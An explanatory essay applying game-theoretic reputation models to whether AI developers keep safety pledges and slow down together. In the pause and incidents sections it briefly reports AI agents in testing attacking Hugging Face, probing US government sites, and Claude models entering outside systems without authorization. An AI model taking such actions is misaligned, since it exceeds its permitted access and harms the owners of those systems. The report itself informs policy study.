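# Whether more committed firms can reduce cooperation among AI developers, and whether clearing their past breaches helps

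## The two questions and the ideas they rest on

Companies that build advanced AI have made many public promises about safety. Courts and regulators can enforce few of these promises, so a company's main reason to keep its word is the expectation that others will notice a breach and treat it differently afterwards. Reputation models study such situations using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In these models, some players always keep their word, the rest keep it only when doing so benefits them, and nobody can see directly which kind of player they are facing. Two questions about these models matter for AI developers. Can there be less cooperation when a larger share of companies always keep their word? And does it help if a company can clear a past breach from its record?

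### A pause and a payoff table

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the models it meant to release next, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. The security work had brought "great cost and delays", and the new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as whatever it monitored. Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, relays a Bloomberg report that in September Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the company might go further and slow its most advanced work. He said it could coordinate this with other developers, but that it was unclear whether all of them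 would agree. Two weeks later OpenAI halted training for the second time in three months, Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

In a simplified version of the situation, OpenAI and one rival each choose once, simultaneously, whether to slow down. The table gives OpenAI's payoffs; the rival's are symmetric.

| | Rival slows down | Rival keeps going |
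|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI slows down** | 1 | −ℓ |
| **OpenAI keeps going** | b | 0 |

Each company gets 1 if both slow down and 0 if both keep going. If only one slows down, it loses ℓ and the other gets b, the temptation. This is larger than 1 because the company that keeps going gains a lead as well as a safer rival.

An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing its choice alone. This table has only one, in which both firms keep going. A firm that keeps going gets b instead of 1 if its rival slows down, and 0 instead of −ℓ if its rival keeps going too. The same holds for the rival. Both therefore get 0, although both would prefer the 1 they would get by slowing down together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, where slowing down is cooperation and keeping going is defection.

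People in the industry describe their position in similar terms. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies stated that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI development. OpenAI has argued that a developer holding back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post. Still, OpenAI paused twice without waiting for its rivals. The table leaves out whatever a company gains from its own caution, such as preventing another attack by its agents. Where that gain is larger than what the company loses by the delay, slowing down is the better choice whatever the rival does, and there is no dilemma. The models apply to the further safety steps that a company would skip if it cared only about its own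 results.

### Repetition and types of player

AI companies interact repeatedly, but this may not be enough to make them cooperate. Rasmusen (2005) explains why in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*. If both players know which round is the last, both will defect in it, since nothing comes afterwards. Cooperating in the round before therefore brings no later benefit, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

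Cooperation can survive if the game has no known last round. Under the grim strategy, each player cooperates until someone defects and then defects for ever. If a payoff in the next round is worth a fraction δ of the same payoff now, cooperating for ever is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ), while defecting brings b once and nothing after that. Cooperation therefore holds if δ is at least 1 − 1/b. A company has to value the next round at least half as much as this one when b = 2, and at least three quarters as much when b = 4. Many other patterns, including permanent defection, are also equilibria of the endless game, so repetition alone predicts very little.

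In Rasmusen's view, the most successful answer to the puzzle has been to make players unsure about whom they are facing. Reputation models do this by including commitment types, who follow a fixed rule even when breaking it would benefit them, and strategic types, who cooperate only when it is in their interest. The honest share, π, is the fraction of commitment types in the population. In Li and Lukyanov (2025), *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game*, the source of the payoffs in the table above, commitment types cooperate with a partner whose record is clear and defect, as punishment, against a partner whose record carries a mark. Strategic players in the model also differ in ℓ, the harm they suffer when they cooperate with a defector, and each knows only its own ℓ.

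### What a record tells a stranger

People can't observe a company's type directly, but they can estimate it from the company's record. For example, a group of 100 companies might contain 50 commitment types, all with clear records, and 50 strategic companies, of which 30 have a mark for past defection and 20 do not. Of the 70 companies with clear records, 50 are commitment types, so a clear record raises the chance that a company is a commitment type from 50% to 50/70, or about 71%. This calculation uses Bayes' rule, which weighs each explanation by how common it was to begin with and how often it would produce the observed evidence. A marked company in this example is certainly strategic. If commitment types sometimes defected by accident, a mark would lower the chance that a company is a commitment type, but not to zero.

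A company's reputation is the estimate that others form in this way, and it matters because they act on it. A strategic company facing a cooperative partner gives up b − 1 by cooperating. It will cooperate if the better treatment it later receives for having a clear record is worth more than b − 1. The commitment types provide the initial incentive, because they cooperate with companies that have clear records and defect against those with marked ones, without calculating whether doing so benefits them.

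Everyone can see a public record, but only a player's next partner sees the record in Li and Lukyanov's paper. It holds a single bit, marked or clear, and they call the mark a stigma. A player gets one by defecting against someone who cooperated, but if both players defect, neither gets one.

### Tipping points, complements and substitutes

A game can have several equilibria, some stable and some unstable. Suppose that strategic companies will take a costly safety step only if they expect more than 60% of the others to take it. Then everybody taking it is an equilibrium, and so is nobody taking it. Both are stable because if a few companies deviate, the others have no reason to follow and the few do best by switching back. At exactly 60%, companies are indifferent, so the share could in principle stay there too. But if it falls to 59%, the step is no longer worth taking and companies drop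 it until none is left, and if it rises to 61%, they all join. This unstable equilibrium is a tipping point, which separates the starting points that lead to one stable outcome from those that lead to the other.

The two stable outcomes arise because each company's cooperation makes cooperating more attractive to the others. Economists call such actions strategic complements. The actions are strategic substitutes if one company's cooperation makes cooperating less attractive to another. The payoff table allows either. A company that cooperates earns b − 1 less than it would by defecting if its rival cooperates, and ℓ less if its rival defects. If ℓ is larger, a company loses less by cooperating when its rival does too, so the actions are complements. If b − 1 is larger, it loses more, and the actions are substitutes. With ℓ at 0.8, a temptation b of 1.5 gives complements and a temptation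 of 3 gives substitutes.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, believes that safety practices are complements. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recounts asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few did so, he writes, the other companies "almost without fail" took more interest in that practice. This is an executive's account of his own company's influence, so it should be discounted somewhat, but the mechanism is plausible. Amodei also accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real". That race also involves complements, because one company's corner-cutting makes cutting corners more attractive to the next.

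### What AI developers have promised

The promises come in three main groups. In 2023, leading developers made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on these commitments and found large differences. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a framework setting thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

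The companies' own frameworks are the third group, and the most detailed. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have followed. A typical framework lists levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards a model must have at each. Some of the promises depend on what rivals do, so a company could keep them and still defect. Williams and Freund point to a footnote in earlier versions of Anthropic's policy that let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection.

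A newer pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, and President Trump called it "morally binding", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The signers agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

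### Pledges, types, breaches and incidents

Signing a pledge doesn't show that a company can be relied on, because either type of company may make a public promise. A strategic company has as much reason to look trustworthy as a trustworthy one does, and signing requires little of it. All six companies at the White House signed, but the share of them that is honest could still be anything from zero to one.

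Conduct is better evidence, though it is often consistent with both types. OpenAI's framework required it to slow development of its Astra model until it had the right safeguards, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and OpenAI slowed down. A commitment type would have done that whatever the consequences for itself. A strategic company might have done the same if it judged, a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack, that ignoring its framework would hurt it more than the delay. To tell the two apart, one would need to see what the company did when keeping the promise was clearly against its interests.

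A breach is conduct that breaks a pledge while the pledge is in force. If a company openly weakens the pledge beforehand, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause, that is a revision. People may resent a revision just as much, but they know what the company now promises.

An incident is a harmful or dangerous event involving an AI system, whether or not anyone had promised to prevent it. Mascellino mentions four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models entered outside systems without authorization during tests. To call one of them a breach, a critic has to name the pledge it broke. That has become easier, because under the accord companies should ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. A breach can also happen without an incident, as when a company quietly skips a promised outside audit and nothing goes wrong.

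The stigma in Li and Lukyanov's model marks only defection against a partner who was cooperating. A company that broke its pledge while its rival was also breaking one would not be stigmatized.

### The two questions, stated exactly

The first question is whether cooperation in equilibrium can fall when the honest share, π, rises while the temptation and how the record works stay fixed.

"Less cooperation" can mean that a smaller fraction of strategic companies cooperates, or that a smaller fraction of all companies does, including the commitment types. These two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose π, the share of commitment types, is 20%, and 60% of strategic companies cooperate with partners whose records are clear. Total cooperation with such partners is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 68%. If π rises to 50% and the strategic figure falls to 50%, the total rises to 75%. If the strategic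 figure falls to 30% instead, the total falls to 65%. Li and Lukyanov also track cooperation across all meetings, including those with marked partners, which depends on how many companies are marked. Where a game has more than one equilibrium, the answer can also differ between equilibria, so a claim that honesty lowers cooperation should specify both the measure and the equilibrium.

The second question is whether cooperation rises or falls with ρ, the probability that a stigma disappears before the next partner sees it. In the example of the 100 companies, clearing 15 of the 30 marks would leave 85 clear records, and the chance that a clear record belongs to a commitment type would drop from 71% to 59%. This calculation covers only what a stranger can infer from a record, and leaves out any effect on how companies behave.

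"Erasable" covers at least three arrangements. An outside body may clear a breach by a rule, for instance once the company has repaired the damage and passed an audit. The company may clear the breach itself, by taking down the old promise or burying the evidence. Or the breach may stop being shown after a set time. Depending on the arrangement, a strategic company would have reason to make repairs, hide the evidence or wait. In Li and Lukyanov's model, every marked player has the same chance of being cleared and can do nothing to improve it. This is fairly close to a record that lapses with time, but a poor match for arrangements where a company has to earn clearance or can clear its own record.

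## The case that more committed firms bring more cooperation

The classical theory of reputation implies that more committed firms cannot reduce cooperation. In this theory, a larger share of honest players gives strategic players more reason to cooperate, and even a tiny share can make them cooperate for most of a long game.

### A small chance of meeting tit-for-tat

When both companies are strategic and know how long the game is, cooperation unravels backward from the last round, but each step of this reasoning requires certainty. In round nine of ten, a company must be sure that its rival will defect in round ten whatever happens now. In round eight, it must also be sure that its rival is sure of the same thing.

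Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) removed the certainty about what kind of opponent a company faces in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. In their model, company A thinks there is a probability π that company B can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying A's previous move. Otherwise B is strategic. If A's opponents come from a large population, π is the share of honest companies in it.

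A can cooperate until B first defects, and defect from then on. If B is the tit-for-tat type, A earns 1 in each of the n remaining rounds. If B is strategic, A loses at most ℓ. The plan is therefore worth at least πn − ℓ. With π at 1% and ℓ at 0.8, this is positive when more than 80 rounds remain.

A strategic B imitates tit-for-tat for certain until fairly late in the game. If B defects after A has cooperated, A learns that B is strategic, because the tit-for-tat type would never do that. The unravelling argument then applies and both defect until the end, so B gets at most b from the defection and nothing afterwards. If B copies tit-for-tat instead, its total never falls more than b + ℓ below A's, and A's total is large when many rounds remain.

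Kreps and colleagues turned this into a limit on defection. Leave aside any equilibrium that both players could swap for another with one of them better off and neither worse off. In the equilibria that are left, and in the units of the payoff table, nobody defects while more than

3 + (2b + 4ℓ)/π

rounds remain. The length of the game does not appear in the formula. With b at 1.5 and ℓ at 0.8, the limit is 623 rounds when π is 1%, 65 rounds when it is 10%, and 34 when it is 20%. In a game of 1,000 rounds, raising π from 1% to 10% therefore increases the number of rounds in which both are certain to cooperate from 377 to 935. The other equilibria also have a limit on the number of rounds with a defection, which is higher but equally independent of the game's length.

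Cooperation still lasts until near the end even if A knows that B is strategic, as long as B isn't sure that A knows. B keeps imitating tit-for-tat in the hope of fooling A, and A pretends to be fooled because A does better that way.

These limits are loose, as Kreps and colleagues point out. If A is certain that it faces tit-for-tat, with b at 1.5 and ℓ at 1, the formula allows defection in the last ten rounds, although A would defect only in the last one. A limit that falls as π rises doesn't prove that actual cooperation rises at every step. Proving that requires a game short enough to solve exactly.

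### The threshold in a two-round game

Two companies play the game twice, and each is a tit-for-tat type with probability π. A strategic company always defects in the second round, so it only has to decide whether to cooperate in the first. The table shows a strategic company's total payoff over both rounds.

| | Rival plays tit-for-tat | Strategic rival cooperates first | Strategic rival defects first |
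|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate, then defect** | 1 + b | 1 | −ℓ |
| **Defect twice** | b | b | 0 |

Early cooperation gains 1 against a tit-for-tat rival. Against a strategic rival, it loses b − 1 if the rival also cooperates early and ℓ if the rival defects. If strategic rivals cooperate early, doing the same is worthwhile when π is at least (b − 1)/b. *Cooperation without Reputation* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1996) derives the same threshold. The threshold is one third when b is 1.5 and two thirds when b is 3, so a larger temptation to defect requires more committed companies.

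If strategic rivals defect early, the threshold is instead ℓ/(1 + ℓ), or 44% when ℓ is 0.8. When b is 1.5, actions are complements. No strategic company then cooperates early if π is below 33%, and all of them do if it is above 44%. Between those values, either outcome is stable, and a higher π lowers the share of the others that a strategic company must expect to cooperate before it will do so. That share is 79% when π is 36% and 44% when π is 40%.

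When b is 3, actions are substitutes and early cooperation rises gradually with π. The share of strategic companies that cooperate early is zero until π reaches 44%, about 17% when π is 50%, 58% when π is 60%, and 100% from 67% on. In both versions, more committed companies make early cooperation by strategic companies either more common or easier to reach.

In a longer game, cooperation can be worthwhile even if far fewer than a third of companies are committed at the start. Strategic companies that defect along the way reveal themselves, so tit-for-tat types make up a growing share of the companies that have never defected. Suppose π starts at 10%, and by the ninth round of ten only 22% of strategic companies have never defected. Tit-for-tat types are then a third of the companies with clean histories, which is enough to make cooperation worthwhile in the ninth round when b is 1.5.

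### What a patient player can secure

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine later proved a more general result, about how much a patient player can earn by imitating a commitment type. *Reputation Effects* (Mailath 2007) illustrates it with a firm that sells to a new customer each period. The firm chooses its effort, and the customer buys an expensive product or a cheap one without seeing the firm's choice. The firm's payoff comes first in each cell.

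| | Expensive product | Cheap product |
|---|---|---|
| **High effort** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Low effort** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If they met only once, the firm would make little effort, the customer would buy the cheap product, and both would get 1. If the firm sells forever and puts a weight δ of at least one half on the next period, its average payoff in equilibrium can be anything from 1 to 2.

Now suppose customers see past effort and think there is a 1% chance that the firm is of a type that always makes high effort. A strategic firm can imitate this type. A customer will buy the cheap product only if she thinks high effort is at most 50% likely. If the firm makes high effort in that period, the estimated chance that it is the committed type at least doubles, by Bayes' rule. Six doublings take 1% to 64%, and above 50% customers always buy the expensive product. The firm therefore gets 0 at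 most six times and 2 in every other period, so its average payoff is at least 2δ⁶. That is 1.47 when δ is 0.95 and 1.88 when δ is 0.99. If customers start at 10%, three doublings are enough, and the minimum when δ is 0.95 rises from 1.47 to 1.71.

No equilibrium can give the firm less than this, since it could always imitate the committed type. This minimum approaches 2 as the firm becomes more patient, however unlikely the committed type is. Mailath stresses that the probability of a committed type must be above zero, and that it must be the right type. If customers think the firm is either strategic or committed to low effort, the range of equilibrium payoffs hardly changes.

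This strongly supports the classical view when a company faces many small customers. The support is weaker when two AI developers face each other, because both care about the future. A customer who buys once responds only to the effort she expects now, while a patient rival also has to consider what its response may lead to later.

Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, adapt an example from Schmidt in which this makes the result fail. Player 1 is strategic with probability 80%. With probability 10% it always takes the action that lets both players earn 10, and with probability 10% it does so until player 2 departs from an expected pattern, then turns hostile. In that pattern, player 2 alternates between the response that gives both players 10 and one that gives itself 9 and harms player 1. Player 2 earns 9.5 on average. If it always chose the response worth 10,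 it would risk turning player 1 hostile and could expect at most 9.1. So it keeps harming player 1 every other round, even though it is certain that player 1 will behave well. With the harm set just under 8, player 1 averages barely more than 1. Mailath and Samuelson say the general results weaken gradually as the two players become more alike in patience.

The result is also limited when customers see only an imperfect signal of the firm's effort. The firm still gets its minimum payoff, but customers eventually learn whether it is strategic, and its reputation fades. That minimum applies to the firm's earnings averaged over the whole game, so its conduct can still worsen later on.

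### Strangers and partial records

In *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018), players from a very large population meet a new partner each round and see a random sample of that partner's past actions. Nearly all players are strategic and very patient. A small fraction follow fixed rules, which can be almost any rules, including bad ones.

Without committed players, full cooperation is always possible, and many strategies sustain it. When a few players are committed, the outcome depends on whether actions are complements or substitutes.

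Where actions are complements (b − 1 is less than ℓ) and players see at least two of a partner's past actions, cooperation survives, and essentially one pattern of behaviour supports it. Players cooperate with a partner who shows no defections and defect against one who shows two or more. If the partner shows exactly one, some players defect. In Heller and Mohlin's worked example, the committed players choose at random each round. One sixth of strategic players defect after seeing one defection, and the rest defect only after seeing two. If 1% of the population chooses at random, strategic players defect in only about 0.5% of their meetings.

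The same few committed players destroy cooperation when actions are substitutes, meaning that defecting gains less against a likely defector than against a likely cooperator. Since some players defect more than others, a partner with a bad record is more likely to defect again. Strategic players therefore have more reason to cooperate with partners whose records are bad. Someone who always defects then gets the best treatment, and the only equilibrium is for everyone to defect. This conclusion assumes that players react only to their partner's record. For players who can also take account of the date and their own past, Heller and Mohlin prove only that full cooperation is impossible.

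The outcome also depends on what the record contains, as the next table shows. Heller and Mohlin assume throughout that b is less than ℓ + 2, so mutual cooperation gives the largest joint payoff.

| What players see of a partner's past meetings | Condition for full cooperation | With ℓ at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The partner's own actions | b − 1 < ℓ | b below 1.8 |
| Both sides' actions, or only whether both cooperated | b − 1 < (ℓ + 1)/2 | b below 1.9 |
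| The partner's actions towards cooperators only | none | b below 2.8 |

The last kind of record works best because it does not show defections against a defector, so players can punish without harming their own reputation. The stigma in Li and Lukyanov's model has the same property.

Heller and Mohlin let the fraction of committed players shrink towards zero. Their results therefore show how a very small share of such players can help or harm cooperation, but they don't settle whether raising that share from 10% to 20% helps.

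### Experiments

Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the 1982 theory by changing what participants believed about their opponents. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe the design, in which each participant made 200 choices. One group played 20 games of ten rounds, keeping the same partner within each game, and another group met a new partner for every choice. Two more groups played ten-round games in which the opponent might be a computer playing tit-for-tat, with a 50% chance in one group and a 0.1% chance in the other.

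Cooperation was highest among players with a 50% chance of having a computer as their partner and lowest among those who changed partners every time. By the end of the session, the three groups playing ten-round games cooperated more than 60% of the time in round one, more than 50% for at least six rounds, and less than 10% in the last round. This is roughly what the theory predicts. In the group with changing partners, cooperation was below 30% in the last ten rounds.

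A tit-for-tat computer never defects first, so people in the 50% group had fewer occasions to retaliate, and this alone would raise their cooperation. In round one, before anyone had seen the opponent act, the 50% group cooperated less than the ordinary partners did. The experiment supports the idea that people cooperate more when their opponents are committed, but it is weaker evidence that they do so because they believe such opponents are present.

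Some of the cooperation also had nothing to do with reputation. People who changed partners every round could not build one, yet some kept cooperating through all 200 rounds. Andreoni and Miller concluded that a significant number of people are altruistic. Cooper and colleagues compared 20 single games with two ten-round games and estimated that 12–13% of their subjects were altruists. Cooperation in the ten-round games fell more slowly than the theory predicts, and they concluded that neither reputation nor altruism alone explained the results.

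Cox, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Revealed Reputations in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, report a result that fits the theory less well. They showed people how their opponent had played in an earlier experiment, which should leave the opponent with no reputation to build. Cooperation rose anyway. Good histories increased trust, and bad ones did not reduce it. This counts against imitation as the main cause of cooperation, but it suggests that people respond to evidence of a cooperative partner.

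A bigger worry is that strategic people learn to defect earlier. In a 1986 experiment by Selten and Stoecker, the round in which players intended to first defect moved from 9.2 in the 13th game to 7.4 in the 25th. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), Embrey and colleagues re-analysed five experiments with 340 subjects and added a new one. They found the same drift in all six once people had settled on cooperating up to a chosen round and then defecting. The drift was slow, and in their simulations it never quite stopped.

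*Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017) tested whether real people keep defecting earlier as they replay the game. Its 94 subjects played up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays, with b at 2 and ℓ at 1. First defections came earlier for about a week and then stabilized. Thirty-six players, almost 40%, almost never defected first throughout the experiment, even though they earned significantly less than the rest. The others settled on defecting from about round eight on average. This is close to what the two-round calculation implies. At a b of 2 the threshold is 50%, so a committed share of 40% should not be enough to keep strategic players cooperating in the ninth round.

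Mao and colleagues then varied the share of committed players in a simulation. When the share was below about 10%, strategic players ended up defecting from the first round. Above that, the first defection came later as the share rose, approaching the last round as the share neared 100%. This is the most direct support for the classical answer, but they varied the share only in simulation. The human subjects were a single population that was unusually cooperative from the first day, and they could have guessed that they would meet the same people again.

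### It matters what the committed players do

This argument depends on committed firms that punish defection. Against a company that always cooperates, defecting in both rounds of the two-round game earns 2b, while cooperating in the first and defecting in the second earns 1 + b, which is b − 1 less. Unconditional cooperators therefore give a strategic company no incentive to cooperate, as Cooper and colleagues note.

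Companies that cooperate unconditionally can reduce cooperation if they replace companies that punish defection. Suppose b is 1.5 and 40% of companies play tit-for-tat. Then there is an equilibrium in which every company cooperates in the first round. If half of the tit-for-tat companies start cooperating unconditionally, only 20% of companies still punish, which is below the threshold of one third. Every strategic company now defects, and first-round cooperation falls from 100% to 40%, although the share of committed companies is still 40%.

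Kreps and colleagues also examined a milder type, a player who enjoys cooperating as long as the other side does too. Cooperation until the last few rounds is then an equilibrium, but only if each player thinks the other might be of this type. Long cooperation is guaranteed with tit-for-tat types, but here it also requires each side to expect the other to cooperate, because permanent defection remains an equilibrium.

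There is some reason to expect the right types to exist. The resilient players in Mao and colleagues' experiment cooperated only until their partner defected. Guttman's *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation* uses an evolutionary model to explain the uncertainty about types that Kreps and colleagues had assumed. Neither study shows how common such types are among companies.

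An AI developer that kept to its safety framework whatever its rivals did would be an unconditional cooperator. Its own models would be safer, but its conduct would give strategic rivals no reason to follow. The footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protection was closer to tit-for-tat, and according to the classical argument, a credible threat of that kind makes others cooperate. Punishment may not be enough, though. Li and Lukyanov's commitment types defect against marked partners, yet cooperation can be lower when these types make up a larger share.

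## The model in which more honest players can go with less cooperation

Li and Lukyanov's model has an equilibrium in which cooperation falls as the honest share rises, even though the honest players punish defectors. That equilibrium is a tipping point, so a population is unlikely to stay there. At the model's stable equilibria, a larger honest share either raises cooperation among the young or leaves it at its maximum.

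### Two meetings and one mark

Each player lives for two periods and plays the game in the payoff table once in each. It meets an old player from another group when it is young, and a young player when it is old. No two players meet twice. For example, a junior professional might work on one project with a senior from another organization, and later be the senior on a new project.

Every player starts with a clear record. A stigma matters only if a player gets it while young, by defecting against an old player who cooperates, because old players leave the game after their meeting.

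Honest players follow their fixed rule of defecting only against marked partners. Strategic players defect when old, because they have no later meeting to protect. When young, they defect against a marked elder, because only strategic players get marks and a strategic elder will defect. Their only hard choice comes when they are young and the elder has a clear record, because the elder may be honest and cooperate, or strategic and defect.

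The choice depends on the young player's ℓ, its private loss from cooperating with a defector. A player with a small ℓ risks little by cooperating, so strategic young players cooperate with a clear elder if their ℓ is at most some cutoff x, and defect otherwise. Because ℓ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, x is also the share of strategic young players who cooperate.

The reward for a clear record comes in old age. The young partner will cooperate if it is honest, or if it is strategic with a loss below the cutoff. The chance of this is

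q = π + (1 − π)x.

A strategic old player then defects against this cooperative partner and receives b. If its record had been marked, its partner would certainly have defected and it would have received 0. Strategic players in this model therefore behave well when young so that they can exploit a partner later.

### When cooperating is worth it

A young player facing a clear elder needs to know how likely that elder is to be honest. Strategic elders have a mark only if they met an honest player in their own youth, which has probability π, and defected, which has probability 1 − x. They are therefore clear with probability 1 − π(1 − x), while honest elders are always clear. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a clear elder is honest is

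h = π / [π + (1 − π)(1 − π(1 − x))].

If π is 60% and x is 24%, for example, 46% of strategic elders have a mark and h is 73%.

The next table gives a strategic young player's total payoff over both periods.

| | Elder is honest | Elder is strategic |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1 + bq | −ℓ + bq |
| **Defect** | b | bq |

Against an honest elder, cooperating is better by 1 − b + bq, which can be negative. Against a strategic elder it is worse by ℓ, and it protects nothing, because mutual defection leaves no mark. A player whose loss is exactly x must be indifferent between the two actions, so

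h(1 − b + bq) = (1 − h)x.

The left side is positive only if q is above 1 − 1/b. When b is 3, a strategic player will cooperate only if it thinks the probability that its next partner will cooperate is above two thirds.

Putting the formulas for h and q into this condition gives a quadratic equation for the cutoff:

π[1 − b(1 − π)] + (1 − π)[bπ − (1 − π)]x − π(1 − π)x² = 0.

Any solution strictly between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium. The two extremes, where none or all of the strategic young players cooperate with a clear elder, can also be equilibria.

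### One equilibrium or three

If no strategic young player cooperates, q equals π. When π is at most 1 − 1/b, none of them gains by starting to cooperate, so x = 0 is an equilibrium.

If they all cooperate, nobody gets a mark and a clear record carries no information, so h equals π. A player who cooperates with an honest elder then gains exactly 1, however large b is, because the player gets back in old age the b given up now. With a strategic elder, the most exposed player loses 1 by cooperating. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile for everyone, and x = 1 is an equilibrium, if at least half the population is honest (π ≥ 1/2).

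When b is no more than about 1.618 (the positive solution of b² − b − 1 = 0), there is only one equilibrium for each value of π. With b at 1.5, no strategic young player cooperates until π reaches one third, and all of them do once it reaches one half. In between, cooperation rises steeply with π, which agrees with the classical theory. An increase in π from 40% to 45% raises x from 41% to 72%, and q from 64% to 85%.

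When b is above 2 and π lies between 1/2 and 1 − 1/b, there are three equilibria: x = 0, x = 1 and one in between. When b is between 1.618 and 2, there is also more than one equilibrium for some honest shares.

Games with several equilibria usually have strategic complements. Here the actions are substitutes within a single meeting, because b − 1 is above 1 and ℓ is at most 1, but they are complements across generations. A clear record is worth more when more of the next generation will reward it, so a young player has more reason to cooperate if it expects its successors to cooperate.

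### Raising the honest share when b is 3

With a temptation of 3, the model has three equilibria when the honest share is between one half and two thirds. The table shows what happens to each as π rises.

| Honest share π | x at the interior equilibrium | q at the interior equilibrium | q when x = 0 | q when x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 75% | 55% | 100% |
| 60% | 24% | 70% | 60% | 100% |
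| 65% | 6% | 67% | 65% | 100% |

At the interior equilibrium, cooperation falls as the share of honest players rises. The strategic share falls by more than the honest share rises, so the total, q, falls. Young players' rate of cooperation across all their meetings, including those with marked elders, also falls, from 65% to 57% to 53%.

That last rate leaves out old players. Honest old players always cooperate, because every young partner has a clear record, and strategic old players never do. If both ages are counted, cooperation at the interior equilibrium is 60%, then 58%, then 59%, so most of the fall disappears.

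The larger problem is that the interior equilibrium is unstable. Suppose that π is 60% and strategic players expect 30% of other strategic players to cooperate, slightly more than the equilibrium figure of 24%. Cooperating is then worthwhile for 41% of them. If they all expect 41%, it becomes worthwhile for 69%, and if they expect 69%, it becomes worthwhile for everyone. If they start by expecting 20%, the share falls to 12% and then to zero. Li and Lukyanov prove that the interior equilibrium is unstable throughout the region with three equilibria. The extremes are stable, and the interior equilibrium is the tipping point between them.

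A lower tipping point helps cooperation. When π is 55%, the tipping point is 45%, so an expectation of 30% falls to 11% and then to zero. When π is 60%, the same expectation leads to full cooperation by the young. Adding honest players therefore improves the outcome, although x and q at the tipping point are both lower.

The interior figures are best read as the share of all young players who must be strategic cooperators before cooperation sustains itself: about 20% when 55% of players are honest, about 10% at 60%, and only 2% at 65%. The requirement falls because a larger honest share supplies more of the necessary cooperation and makes a clear elder less likely to be a defector.

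In the stable equilibria, adding honest players never reduces cooperation. In the low equilibrium, where no strategic young player cooperates, q equals π and rises with it. In the high one, where they all cooperate, q stays at 100%. The low equilibrium disappears once π passes two thirds, because honest players alone then make a clear record worth protecting. If a population were at the low equilibrium with π at 65%, q would be 65%, and a few more honest players would raise it to 100%.

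This does not depend on setting b at 3. If honesty, π, rises while the cutoff, x, stays the same, cooperating becomes more attractive to the player who was indifferent. To make that player indifferent again, x has to rise at a stable interior equilibrium and fall at an unstable one. In this model, a cutoff that falls as honesty rises is therefore a sign that the equilibrium is a tipping point.

At the high equilibrium, all young players cooperate but strategic old players still defect, so with π at 60% the overall cooperation rate is 80%. At the low equilibrium, it is 53%.

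### How the claim changed

Earlier versions of the paper made a stronger claim. *Intergroup cooperation and reputation for honesty in an OLG framework* (Li and Lukyanov, October 2025 working paper; OLG stands for overlapping generations) argued that a larger honest share can reduce cooperation by causing a switch between equilibria. All young players might cooperate at first, but after the honest share π rises a little, players might come to expect defection, and cooperation would collapse.

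Such a collapse is possible, but the argument gives no reason to think honesty would cause it. Players could already have switched to the low equilibrium before π rose. The rise in π makes that switch harder because it lowers the tipping point, so expectations have to fall further before cooperation collapses.

By November 2025 the paper was titled *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* and stated that "honesty can backfire". In that version, Li and Lukyanov relied on the falling interior equilibrium without asking whether it was stable. They also mistakenly set the chance that an elder with a clear record is honest at π, the same as for anyone else, although a clear record is evidence of honesty.

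Correcting this changes the numbers but not the direction of the result. With b at 3 and π at 55%, 60% and 65%, the interior cutoff is 66%, 38% and 10% under the November formula, and 45%, 24% and 6% in the current version. The old cutoffs were too high because the old beliefs overstated the danger of clear elders.

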